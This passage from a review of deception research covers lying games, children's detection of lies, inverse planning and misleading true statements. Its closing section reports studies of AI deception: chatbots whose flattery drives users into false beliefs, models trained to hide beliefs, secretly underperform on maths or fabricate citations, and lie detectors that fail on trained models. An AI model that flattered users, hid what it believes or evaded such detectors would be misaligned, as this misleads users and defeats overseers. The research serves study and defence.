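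The marble experiments are a poor guide to how strong conscience is in other settings. The students were told to win by as much as possible in a game where lying was an ordinary move, and they had no reputation to protect. People probably worry less about honesty under these conditions than when they fill out a tax form or talk to a friend.

### What children need to catch a liar

If detecting a lie requires theory of mind, children should get better at it as their theory of mind develops. In *It takes one to know one*, Yeter, Kooi and colleagues (2025) tested 128 Dutch-speaking children aged 4 to 14, mostly by telling them two illustrated stories.

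In the first story, a girl moves her brother's chocolate from a drawer to a toy box and doesn't notice that he is watching through a window. Their mother later moves it again. Children who understand first-order false beliefs know that the brother will look in the toy box. Those who understand second-order beliefs also know that his sister expects him to look in the drawer.

In the second story, a mother finds a half-eaten apple in her bed and asks her two sons who put something there. Peter says he didn't put anything in her bed. Tom says he didn't put an apple in her bed. Their mother hadn't mentioned an apple, so Tom has given himself away. Psychologists call this slip semantic leakage. The experimenter asked the children in the study who had put the apple there and why they thought so.

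Eighty-seven per cent of the children chose Tom, but some did so for reasons such as his green shirt, which matched the apple. Only 73 per cent both chose him and explained the slip. That proportion rose from 25 per cent at age five, a group of only four children, to 70 per cent at six, 90 per cent at nine and 100 per cent from age twelve.

Among children who could explain the brother's false belief, 79 per cent also explained Tom's slip, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. Among children of the same age, those who explained the false belief had roughly three times the odds of explaining the slip. This estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 8.85), partly because only 21 children failed to explain the brother's belief. Understanding second-order beliefs made no clear additional difference.

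Yeter and colleagues conclude that theory of mind is crucial for detecting lies, but both tasks required children to put a reason into words, so children with better language skills would tend to do well on both. When the researchers scored the false-belief answers without the explanations, neither first-order nor second-order understanding clearly predicted which children would explain the slip.

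Second-order beliefs probably mattered little here because a child can catch Tom just by asking how he could know about the apple, without considering what Tom expected his mother to infer. Tom's mistake was that he hadn't considered what she would infer. Younger children make the same mistake in experiments where many deny peeking at a hidden toy and then correctly name it. Children begin to avoid such slips between the ages of about six and eight, and earlier research links this ability to second-order beliefs. So keeping up a lie may require one more level of reasoning than catching a careless one. But Yeter and colleagues did not ask the children to lie, so the study doesn't show that good liars are also good at catching lies.

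In an earlier study by the same group, adults also caught such slips, identifying the liar 90 per cent of the time when the lie leaked information but doing no better than chance when it didn't. This supports Oey and colleagues' point that accuracy depends on whether the content of a lie gives the judge evidence.

### What a good fit shows about the mind

A model can predict what people do without describing how they think. For example, the computer opponent in the 2019 experiments lies by a rule that ignores the judge. It makes an imaginary second draw and reports whichever of the two draws is better. With a half-red box, its average report is 5.1 after a draw of three, 5.6 after a draw of five and 8.0 after a draw of eight. So it too exaggerates poor draws to about the average and reports good draws almost honestly.

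A player who follows the same rule lies more often after poor draws, tells bigger lies when the box contains more red marbles, and can switch to under-reporting when blue marbles score. The rule therefore reproduces the main patterns in liars' behaviour whenever both players see the same box. It needs changing only for the window experiment, where the imaginary draw has to come from the marbles that the judge can see.

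A liar who follows the new rule has to represent what the judge thinks is in the box, even when the judge is wrong, but doesn't have to calculate the probability of a challenge or simulate the judge simulating the liar. The window experiment is therefore good evidence that people fit their lies to other people's beliefs about the world, but much weaker evidence that they run the recursive calculation.

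Oey and colleagues say that both players reason to at least level 2, since judges consider the liar's goals and liars consider the judge's beliefs. They also say that their data don't establish an upper limit. The claim about judges is less secure, because the judges' own stakes could explain part of their suspicion.

The results are also averages over many people, and an average can fit a model that few individuals follow. If some students always told the truth, some claimed very large numbers and others copied the window, the average lie could still move in the predicted direction. Tan and colleagues' comparison of individuals in Bears and Tracks is stronger on this point because it favoured the full model for most participants. The students in the marble game also played the judge in every other round. This may have made them think about the judge more than people usually do, or they may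 simply have remembered which reports they had doubted themselves.

A better test of the recursion would give the judge a false belief about the liar's goal. Suppose the liar scores for red but knows the judge thinks the liar scores for blue. The judge would then distrust low reports of red marbles and trust high ones more than usual. With a half-red box, judges most readily accepted a report of 6.6 when the liar scored for blue and 3.6 when the liar scored for red. A liar who simulated this judge's suspicions should therefore claim more red marbles than usual, while one who modelled only the judge's view of the box would tell the same lies as usual.

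## Misleading by actions, traces and true statements

Kant's man packs a bag for a holiday he won't take but says nothing, and Mary's remark about Valentino's mononucleosis is true, so neither of them lies. Like liars, though, they are trying to change what someone else believes, so they have to predict what that person will infer. Models of such deception therefore keep the same structure as models of lying, in which the deceiver's choice depends on the judge's predicted inference.

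A deceiver who makes no false assertion avoids the fixed penalty for lying, but actions take time, effort or money whether or not they fool anyone. There are also many more actions to choose from than reports. The contractor has two possible reports, while someone crossing a kitchen can take thousands of routes.

### Inverse planning and its inversion

Planning starts from what an agent wants and believes and works out what the agent should do. Inverse planning goes the other way. As *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) explains, observers recover mental states they cannot see by inverting a model of rational action. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) writes the forward model as a softmax choice, in which an action is less likely the more costly it makes reaching the goal. If the observer knows what the agent believes, the inversion is Bayes'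 rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × Π P(action | belief, goal)

The product runs over the actions the observer has seen.

Suppose the fault in the contractor's building is a weak basement ceiling, and the contractor makes no report. The judge sees only where the contractor holds a site meeting. Hiring a room costs 1. The basement is free, but under a weak ceiling the danger is equivalent to a cost of 2. With an inverse temperature of 2, a contractor who considers only these costs uses the basement 88 per cent of the time if the building is sound and 12 per cent if it is faulty. A judge who sees a basement meeting infers

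P(sound | basement) = (0.7 × 0.881) / (0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.119) = 0.945

After a meeting in a hired room, the probability is only 0.24.

A contractor with a fault can take this inference into account when choosing where to meet. The contractor gets the usual payoff of 1 if the judge accepts the building and −1 if the judge checks it. The judge accepts with probability 0.97 after a basement meeting and 0.11 after one in a hired room. A basement meeting is therefore worth −2 + 0.94 = −1.06 to the contractor, and one in a hired room is worth −1 − 0.78 = −1.78. The contractor now risks meeting in the basement 81 per cent of the time.

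The next table shows what a judge infers, depending on the kind of contractor the judge expects. Contractors with sound buildings have nothing to hide, so in every case they consider only the costs.

| Contractor the judge expects | Uses the basement despite a fault | Sound, given basement | Sound, given hired room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the costs | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Plans around the judge | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
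| Plans around the judge, weak ceiling costs 4 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Plans around the judge, gains or loses 3 instead of 1 | Over 0.99 | 0.67 | Over 0.99 |

In the second row, both probabilities move towards the prior of 0.7, because a clue that the contractor may have staged is weak evidence about the building. In the third, the basement is too dangerous to use as a bluff, so the meeting remains good evidence, like the buyer's long walk for an apple. In the last row, using the basement becomes a sign of faults. Contractors with faults have so much at stake that they nearly always use it, so only a contractor with a sound building would hire a room.

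An agent can also help an observer by planning for what the observer will infer. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes robots that choose actions to make their goals easy to recognize. Such a robot needs the same second-order reasoning, "R thinks that O thinks that R's goal is G", but uses it to help the observer infer the correct goal.

### The snack theft

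In *Leave a trace*, Teo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested both sides of this reasoning with a story about a stolen snack. One of two people who share an apartment has walked to the fridge, taken a snack and carried it back to their room, dropping crumbs somewhere on the way. A detective sees the crumbs and has to decide who took the snack.

The model has four agents. A naive suspect takes the shortest path. A naive detective assumes suspects do this, and so performs ordinary inverse planning. A sophisticated suspect plans around the naive detective, which Teo and colleagues call inverse inverse planning. A sophisticated detective expects such a suspect. These are levels 0 to 3 in the numbering used for the contractor.

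The suspect gives each path p the cost

C(p) = w × length(p) + (1 − w) × accusation(p)

Here accusation(p) is the chance that the detective blames the suspect for crumbs left on that path. The constant w sets how much the suspect cares about a short walk compared with escaping blame. The naive suspect ignores the second term. A softmax then makes the paths the suspect prefers more likely. Crumbs are equally likely to fall anywhere on the way back, so for each spot the model adds up the chances of taking each path and dropping crumbs there. The detective applies Bayes' rule to these totals. Since there are too many paths to list, the model samples 1,000 for each suspect.

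In the first experiment, 100 people played suspects in nine apartments, drawing routes to the fridge and back for both residents. Half only had to fetch a snack. The other half had to steal a third roommate's snack without leaving obvious evidence, knowing that crumbs would fall but not where. The thieves' routes were about 2.2 tiles longer on average than the other group's (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 3.0). Both groups took routes of about the same length to the fridge, but the thieves took detours on the way back, when crumbs could fall, and often wandered around the kitchen.

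The model reproduced this difference between the outward and return journeys, but its thieves added 4.5 tiles, about twice as many as people did. The experiment compared it with a model that chose paths at random and with the language model GPT-4o, which mostly took the shortest path in both conditions. Neither comparison tests a simpler strategy, such as keeping the crumbs away from one's own door. The experiment therefore shows that people plan around the evidence, but not how fully they simulate the detective. GPT-4o is also an old model, and only 28 per cent of its answers were valid paths. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues tested six models on inducing beliefs by acting instead of talking. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 per cent of 600 tasks and was the only model to beat humans.

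In the second experiment, another 100 people played detectives. After practising as suspects, they saw 27 scenes with crumbs on the floor and moved a slider between "definitely agent A" and "definitely agent B". Half thought that someone had fetched a snack, and half knew about the theft and the thief's wish to avoid blame. Those who knew about the theft were less certain, placing the slider about 10 points closer to the middle on a scale that ran 50 points either way.

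The recursive model predicts this loss of certainty, and its predictions correlated well with the detectives' average answers. But two simpler models did about as well. One simulated suspects who walk at random. The other was a regression that used only each suspect's straight-line distances to the fridge and to the crumbs. The table includes the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit that penalizes extra constants. Lower values are better.

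| Model | Correlation, snack fetched | AIC, snack fetched | Correlation, snack stolen | AIC, snack stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 0.97 | 206 | 0.93 | 203 |
| Random paths | 0.94 | 201 | 0.94 | 203 |
| Distances only | 0.95 | 207 | 0.95 | 185 |

In the theft condition, where deeper reasoning should have mattered most, the distances gave by far the best fit. Teo and colleagues conclude that people are good at planning deceptive actions but may struggle to reason about them. Simulating a sophisticated suspect takes several layers of recursion, and the detectives may have done it noisily or used a shortcut.

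Ordinary distrust could also explain the loss of certainty. A detective who hears that the suspects are devious may put less faith in any crumbs, without working out where a devious suspect would drop them. The recursive model fitted the theft condition partly by assuming noisier suspects, with a softmax temperature of 0.2 compared with 0.05 in the other condition. A stronger test would use scenes like the last row of the contractor table, where planned deception reverses the clue. Distrust alone can move a detective's answer towards the middle of the slider, but moving it past the middle to blame the other suspect would require reasoning about the thief's plan.

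Teo and colleagues suggest rearranging the rooms so that distance is a less reliable guide, and raising the penalty for a false accusation so that detectives have more reason to think hard. They also propose adding other evidence, such as the sound of footsteps. Suspects should then plan differently depending on what they think the detective can see or hear, just as the oil company had to consider what the surveyor had found.

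### Acting for an audience

The thief wants to hide a single act, but people also try to control what others think of them more generally. Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg (2026) tested whether observers can tell when someone is doing this in *Action understanding with presentational goals*. One hundred Americans saw 16 picture stories about three characters, Red, Green and Purple. Purple sees which fruit Red and Green each prefer. Red then picks a fruit before Green does, once while Purple is away and once while Purple is watching. In one story, Red and Green both prefer apples. Red takes the only apple when Purple is away and leaves it for Green when Purple is there.

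After each story, participants judged how Red felt about Green, how much Red cared what Purple thought, and what Red wanted Purple to think. The model, written in memo, gives Red a utility with three parts: Red's own enjoyment of the fruit, Green's enjoyment weighted by how much Red likes Green, and the impression made on Purple. The last part is

−δ × D(Purple's belief after seeing the choice ‖ the belief Red wants Purple to have)

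D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and δ is how much Red cares about what Purple believes. When Purple is away, Purple's belief cannot change, so the divergence term does not affect Red's choice. Red assumes that Purple takes the choice at face value, as the naive detective does. The participant has to recognise that Red may have made the choice to influence Purple's belief.

Red may want Purple to believe something unflattering about Red. In another story, Red leaves the apple for Green in private but takes it when Purple is watching. Participants and the model both inferred that Red likes Green and wants to hide it, as a child might hide a friendship with an unpopular classmate.

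The model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with participants' average judgments of what Red wanted Purple to think, and at 0.88 with their judgments of how Red felt about Green. The correlation was only 0.52 for how much Red cared. Btesh and colleagues raised it to 0.97 with two changes they had not preregistered. They assumed that participants took the question to mean how much Red wanted to seem to like Green, and that about a third of people just looked at whether Red's choice changed when Purple was there.

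A regression on the visible features of each story, with no theory of mind, predicted the average answers about as well as the recursive model did. The recursive model better matched the spread of the answers, which sometimes fell into two clusters. But the regression could produce only roughly bell-shaped spreads, so this comparison is weaker evidence about how people reason than it seems.

Participants may have found these stories easier than the snack thefts because they saw how Red behaved with and without an audience. In the snack thefts, a detective sees one pile of crumbs and has no record of how the suspect behaves when nobody will investigate.

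People can mislead by pretending not to know something. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation* (Mazor, Firestone and Phillips, 2026), 1,001 adults saw the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and then tried to play as if they hadn't. They needed about as many guesses as genuine players and, like them, took longer over uncertain decisions. Other people could not tell who was pretending, although statistical analysis found traces of overacting. To behave like this, pretenders have to simulate their own minds without the knowledge. A contractor who has hidden a fault would need the same skill to look surprised when an inspector finds it.

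### Saying "some" when "all" is true

Words can mislead in a similar way, because listeners also ask why a speaker chose them. If someone says that Mary ate some of the cookies, most people infer that she didn't eat them all. This inference is an implicature, something a speaker communicates without stating. *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It?* points out that the speaker can cancel it by adding that she ate all of them, which would contradict the first statement if "not all" were part of what "some" means.

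Rational speech act models, which developed from Frank and Goodman's work on speakers and listeners, treat this as reasoning about a speaker's choice. For a state s and an utterance u, the equations are

P_speaker(u | s) ∝ P_listener(s | u)^α

P_listener(s | u) ∝ P(s) × P_speaker(u | s)

The recursion starts from a literal listener, who only rules out states in which the utterance is false. The speaker chooses among true utterances according to the probability P that the listener will give to the true state, raised to the power α. This exponent acts as an inverse temperature, since P^α = exp(α × log P).

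Suppose the judge already knows that the building has cracked beams, and thinks it equally likely that only some of them are cracked or that all are. The contractor can say "some of the beams are cracked", which is true in both cases, or "all of the beams are cracked". To a literal listener, "some" leaves the probability that all are cracked at 0.5, and "all" raises it to 1. If all the beams are cracked, a cooperative contractor with α = 2 gives "some" a weight of 0.5² = 0.25 and "all" a weight of 1, and so says "some" with probability 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. If only some are cracked, "some" is the only true option. The judge who hears "some" therefore infers

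P(all | "some") = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.167

The statement is true and rules nothing out, yet it lowers the probability the judge gives to the truth from 0.5 to 0.17. A true statement can't lower that probability for a literal listener, because it removes only false possibilities. The deception comes entirely from the judge's inference about why the contractor didn't say "all".

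*A cognitive analysis of deception without lying* (Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues, 2017) uses a negative α to model a speaker who wants to mislead. This speaker prefers utterances that lead the judge to give the truth less probability. With α = −2 and a judge who expects cooperation, "some" has a weight of 0.167⁻² = 36 and "all" still has a weight of 1, so the contractor says "some" 97 per cent of the time. With the usual payoffs, the probability that the judge accepts that the damage is only partial is 0.94.

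A judge who expects this trick puts the probability that all the beams are cracked at 0.49, close to its starting value, and accepts 51 per cent of the time. If the judge thinks the contractor is equally likely to be helpful or misleading, the probability is 0.37. A suspicious judge avoids the false inference but still can't tell whether all the beams are cracked, because a misleading contractor says "some" in either case.

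### Choosing between a lie and a misleading truth

Deceiving people with true statements is called paltering. *When intents to educate can misinform* notes that paltering can be harder to discover than a lie and easier to deny afterwards, and that the speaker may feel less guilty. The speaker also avoids the penalty that the models attach to lying. If a lie and a misleading truth were equally convincing, a contractor with the penalty fitted in Bears and Tracks, 0.34, would choose the misleading truth 66 per cent of the time. But they may not be equally convincing. According to *Truthfully Misleading*, speakers who commit more strongly to a claim persuade people more easily, but their reputation suffers more if the deception is detected.

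Ransom and colleagues asked 96 psychology students what they would say in seven imagined situations that gave them a reason to deceive. In one, a man comes home from Las Vegas, where he won $2,000 at poker and lost $4,500 at other games. His wife, who believes he has overcome his gambling problems, asks whether he gambled. The students could choose the full truth, two lies, two misleading truths such as "I won $2000 playing Poker", or two evasions. They chose the full truth in 37 per cent of cases, a misleading truth in 37 per cent, an evasion in 15 per cent and a lie in 10 per cent. Although the situations were imagined, the students clearly preferred misleading to lying, since they had as many lies as misleading truths to choose from.

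Unlike lies, misleading truths have the drawback of giving the listener some real information. Ransom and colleagues studied this with a game in which lying was impossible. A pirate and an explorer see four treasure maps, and only the pirate knows which is genuine. The pirate has to reveal a few places where treasure is buried. A misleading hint seems to point to one of the false maps, but may rule out others. An uninformative hint fits all four maps, and a helpful one leaves only the genuine map.

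In the first experiment, 120 students made 30 choices each. They gave the misleading hint less often when it ruled out more maps, and chose the uninformative hint instead. Both they and the explorer knew how many of the pirate's six crew members were deceivers, but this number had no detectable effect. Perhaps turning it into a level of suspicion took too much effort. In the second experiment, participants were told directly whether the explorer expected a hint from a teammate or from an opponent. The 76 participants in the analysis misled far more often when the explorer expected a teammate, although the uninformative hint remained the most popular overall. *Sensitivity to communicative norms when deceiving without lying* similarly reports that people mislead listeners who expect cooperation, and otherwise overwhelmingly prefer to be uninformative.

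In the model, the explorer infers the pirate's α as well as the treasure's location. A trusting explorer thinks the pirate is either helpful or careless. A hint that seems to single out one map looks helpful, so this explorer relies on it more, which is what a deceptive pirate wants. An explorer who is sure the pirate is hostile ignores the apparent message and uses only the facts in the hint. The model reproduces both patterns in people's choices, but Ransom and colleagues compared it with the data only qualitatively. Their statistical tests also treat many choices by the same person as independent, which overstates the precision of the results.

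*Strategies of Deception* (Franke, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous, 2019) compared false statements with false implicatures in a card game. Each of 103 participants saw two cards, one with a green border and one with a red border, and completed the sentence "The green card is the card where ...". A guesser, who could not see the borders, then tried to pick the green card. Some participants had to help the guesser. The others had to make the guesser pick the red card, and both sides knew it. In some rounds, misleading the guesser required a false description, such as saying that all the objects were rockets when only the red card showed nothing but rockets. In others, a true description could mislead. "Some of the objects are keys" was literally true of both cards, but the implied "some but not all" was true only of the red one.

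The guesser was a computer, although participants thought it was a person. In practice rounds, it either believed every description or always picked the opposite card. Of the 64 competitive players, 38 learned its habits well enough for the main analysis, which also excluded a few people who failed a language test. These players used false implicatures to deceive the trusting guesser. When the guesser always picked the opposite card, they told the truth as a double bluff. They chose the winning description more often in this case, perhaps because they could simply describe the green card instead of resisting the urge to do so.

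Overall, players chose the winning description less reliably when it depended on "some" than when it depended on "all" or "none". The results for numbers were like those for literal statements, even though "five of the objects" can mean "at least five". The players who most expected others to read "some" as "not all" used it about as consistently as a false statement against a trusting guesser, but this group was small.

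The false implicatures are puzzling because a rational guesser who knows the speaker is an opponent should ignore them. Franke and colleagues suggest that people can mislead one another this way because they reason only a few levels deep. In two earlier experiments they describe, listeners did draw fewer implicatures from uncooperative speakers. In one, listeners treated both statements and implicatures as true half the time, a sensible response to a speaker who might be bluffing or double-bluffing.

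The card players seem to have found it easier to deceive with false statements than with true ones, whereas Ransom's students preferred misleading truths to lies. However, the card players never had to choose between a lie and a misleading truth in the same round. The game measured how reliably people could use each kind of deception. A false description was also an ordinary move with no penalty, while a gambler answering his wife has to consider what happens if she finds out.

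## When the speaker or the judge is an AI system

A speaker can also mislead someone without wanting them to believe anything in particular. For example, a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user says can leave the user certain of something false. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model how this happens. They wanted to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who, after weeks of talking to a chatbot, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe.

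### A chatbot that agrees with its user

In the model, a user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. They are in fact safe, and the user starts out undecided. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random from their current belief. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each supports the truth with probability 0.6 and the falsehood with probability 0.4.
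3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it flatters, choosing whatever report most raises the user's confidence in the stated opinion, true or not. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

At first, the user assumes that the chatbot never flatters. Each report then multiplies or divides the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, so the user becomes 99 per cent sure of the danger once the reports pointing to it outnumber the others by 12. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. They wrote the model in memo and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π.

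Spirals were very rare when the chatbot never flattered. When it always flattered, half of users spiralled, because its reports carried no information about vaccines and only amplified the user's early opinions. Even flattery in one reply out of ten clearly raised the rate. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that real chatbots flatter 50 to 70 per cent of the time.

The next table shows why, using the same settings with π at 0.5. The figures in the last column are for a conversation that never ends, so they are upper limits for 100 rounds.

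| Chatbot | Report supports the falsehood, user 10% sure of it | User 50% sure | User 90% sure | User ever becomes 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flatters | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Flatters, true reports only | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Makes up random reports half the time | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Flatters, may make up reports | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

A chatbot that makes things up to flatter the user and one that makes things up at random give an undecided user the same mix of evidence. As the user starts to lean towards an opinion, only the flattering chatbot supplies more evidence for it.

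Restricting the chatbot to true reports helps but doesn't solve the problem, because the chatbot can still choose between two true headlines, and at least one of them supports the falsehood 64 per cent of the time. While the user is undecided, these choices cancel out, since the user is as likely to voice one opinion as the other. Once the user leans towards the falsehood by chance, the chatbot withholds much of the evidence that would have corrected the user. In the simulations, a chatbot restricted to true reports caused more spirals than an impartial one even when it flattered the user in only one reply out of ten.

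### A user who knows about the flattery

Chandra and colleagues then gave the user a correct model of the chatbot, except that the user had to learn how often the chatbot flattered. The impartial chatbot is at level 0, the trusting user at level 1, the flatterer at level 2 and this new user at level 3. Because the new user's model already includes flattery, the user doesn't need a general alarm like the one in the Aleph-IPOMDP.

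The informed user discounts agreement. Before the first reply, this user expects the chatbot to flatter half the time. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous and the chatbot agrees, the user's confidence in that claim rises from 0.50 to only 0.53, while a trusting user's would rise to 0.60. A disagreement changes both users' confidence by the same amount. A flatterer that can make things up never disagrees, so a disagreement must be honest, and it is credible for the same reason as the contractor's admission of a fault.

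Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common with a chatbot that flattered 10 to 50 per cent of the time than with an impartial one. Above 50 per cent, spirals became less common because the user quickly noticed the flattery. The truthful flatterer misled informed users more often than the one that made things up. Its agreement is stronger evidence, raising the first user's confidence to 0.58, and it is harder to detect because it agrees at a rate closer to an impartial chatbot's. When the user voices the correct opinion, an impartial chatbot agrees 60 per cent of the time, a truthful flatterer 84 per cent, and a flatterer that makes things up always agrees.

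A Bayesian who starts undecided and has a correct model of the source will become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, however long the conversations last. The same limit applies to the informed user, averaged over the rates of flattery the user considers possible. The large effects in the simulations therefore come from the trusting user, who calculates correctly but has the wrong model of the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues argue that small increases in risk matter when a billion people use a product. Their simulated users have no source of information except the chatbot, which probably makes spirals more likely than for someone who also talks to a doctor.

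The contractor knows whether there is a fault and always wants the judge to believe there is none. By contrast, the flatterer doesn't know whether vaccines are safe, the belief it promotes changes with the user's last remark, and it doesn't plan beyond the current reply. A flatterer that makes up a headline may still be lying about the headline, since it has seen the real one, but the truthful flatterer never lies.

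### Whether language models have a theory of mind

The simulated chatbot works out what its user will infer from each reply, but a real one might flatter from habit, because people rated agreeable answers highly during its training. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether a language model has a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions.

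GPT-4o had to predict whether a character called Jason would open a box beside him or a basket about 50 steps away. The box and the basket each held apples, oranges or both, and the prompts covered all 243 combinations of their contents, Jason's beliefs and his tastes. GPT-4o's predictions best matched a model of rational planning that used beliefs, desires and costs. The task was easy, since the box was the right answer 85 per cent of the time, but a model that always chose the box matched GPT-4o's predictions less closely.

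Muchovej and colleagues then replaced the containers with screenings starting in 5 or 90 minutes, and the fruit with film genres. The logic was the same, but GPT-4o's predictions in the two versions correlated at only 0.48. Its inferences about the character's beliefs correlated at 0.78, and its inferences about the character's preferences at 0.18. This comparison is not quite fair, because a long wait may deter people more or less than a walk across a room.

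Their other test avoids that problem by staying within one version. They applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's own predictions, as in inverse planning, to calculate what it should infer from Jason's choice. Its actual inferences did not match. It also fell short on an easier test, which required only that it predict the action it was explaining when given the mental state it had inferred. Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to perform similarly, but they tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024.

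*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models understand white lies. In each of 100 invented conversations, somebody lies to spare another person's feelings or avoid awkwardness. Other characters come and go, so they know different parts of the story. The models included GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and QwQ-32B. People scored above 85 per cent on every kind of question, although only 12 took part. Even the best models scored below 50 per cent when they had to recognize both that a statement was false and why the speaker had made it.

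The models relied heavily on explicit contradictions. DeepSeek V3's judgements of whether the statement was true were correct in 79 per cent of cases when the conversation included a fact that contradicted it, and in 35 per cent when the conversation never gave the truth. When the model had to explain the speaker's motive in its own words instead of picking from a list, its score fell from 75 to about 30 per cent. Models designed for step-by-step reasoning did not consistently do better.

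These models are all old now, and newer ones do better on at least some tests. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned a probability of almost 100 per cent to the place where a character falsely believed an object to be, and none to the place where it really was. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were much less reliable.

AI systems still have trouble with more deeply nested beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) introduces 1,000 questions written so that no layer of belief can be skipped. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for beliefs of each order, from first to fifth.

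| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92 | 62 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33 | 42.5 | 16 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41 | 17 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60 | 49 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14 |

A liar who fits a lie to what the judge believes has to answer first-order questions, and a judge who considers what the liar expects the judge to believe has to answer second-order ones. The models were prompted directly, so other ways of asking might raise their scores. The order of a question cannot be the only thing that makes it hard, since two of the models did better on third-order questions than on second-order ones.

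Answering questions about a story is different from using a theory of mind to influence someone. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a persuader revealed facts about three policy proposals to try to get a target to choose a particular one. A target who knew every fact would choose a different proposal, but one who learned two particular facts would choose the one the persuader wanted. The persuader therefore had to reveal some facts and withhold others.

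Moore and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's o3 and people could persuade a program that responded only to relevant facts. o3 excelled when it could see what the program knew and valued, but did no better than chance when it had to find this out by asking. People did moderately well in both conditions. With human targets, o3 was more persuasive than people were. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people through rhetoric without planning around what they know and value, so a persuasive AI system may not be simulating its judge. Newer models may differ from o3, since GPT-5 beat people at Slater and colleagues' tasks of inducing beliefs through action.

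### Finding out what a language model believes

The contractor's judge knows that a contractor with a faulty building believes it is faulty, but a judge of a language model can't assume that a model making a false statement believes the statement is false. If developers train a model to say that the sky is green, the model may come to believe it or may produce the words as a reflex, and in either case it isn't lying. *Did you lie?* surveys seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and finds little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

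The researchers therefore trained 13 new models from two versions of Qwen. One kind believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. Others secretly give wrong answers to maths questions in English or make up citations. To build each model, the researchers wrote instructions describing the hidden behaviour, collected the original model's responses under those instructions, and trained it to respond the same way without them. They kept only responses whose written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

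The models had learned from examples of such reasoning, so the reasoning they wrote might not reflect how they reached their answers. The researchers therefore also used new tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. For example, translating "I went to the bakery" into French requires choosing a masculine or feminine form. Models with a hidden belief about gender acted on it in 60 per cent of such tasks with the older version of Qwen and 78 per cent with the newer one. On 94 per cent of new questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

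The researchers compared four lie detectors. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers labelled honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | Another language model reads the reasoning and the answer | 0.95 | 0.82 |
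| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Apollo probe | Activations during the original answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | Yes-or-no answers to 50 irrelevant questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Across 31 models of very different sizes that were told to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. With models trained to lie, only the reasoning judge still worked well. The selection of responses favoured it, because the researchers had kept those whose reasoning revealed the model's belief. The Apollo probe failed partly because of its threshold. It still scored a lie higher than an honest answer about 75 per cent of the time, but the threshold no longer separated the two.

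Suppose the contractor's judge had a detector that caught 82 per cent of lies and cleared 82 per cent of honest statements. A positive result would raise the probability that "no fault" is a lie from 0.176 to 0.49, almost exactly the point where checking becomes worthwhile. If both rates were 65 per cent, the probability would rise only to 0.28. Such results could help decide where to look more closely, but they fall well short of the 95 per cent confidence about a model's beliefs that the researchers give as an example of what a safety argument might need.

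The method is also circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that someone can already detect in some setting. It would have excluded a model that also kept its belief out of its written reasoning. The researchers did not train any model to evade the detectors, either.

### Defining belief by behaviour

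Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception in 2023 that needs no access to a system's reasoning. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. It applies to structural causal games, which are diagrams of how chance events and agents' decisions affect one another and each agent's payoff. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. A speaker deceives a target about a proposition if three conditions hold:

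- The speaker intentionally causes the target's decision.
- The target falsely believes the proposition.
- The speaker does not believe it.

The test of intention is whether the speaker would be content with another policy if the target's decision were guaranteed anyway.

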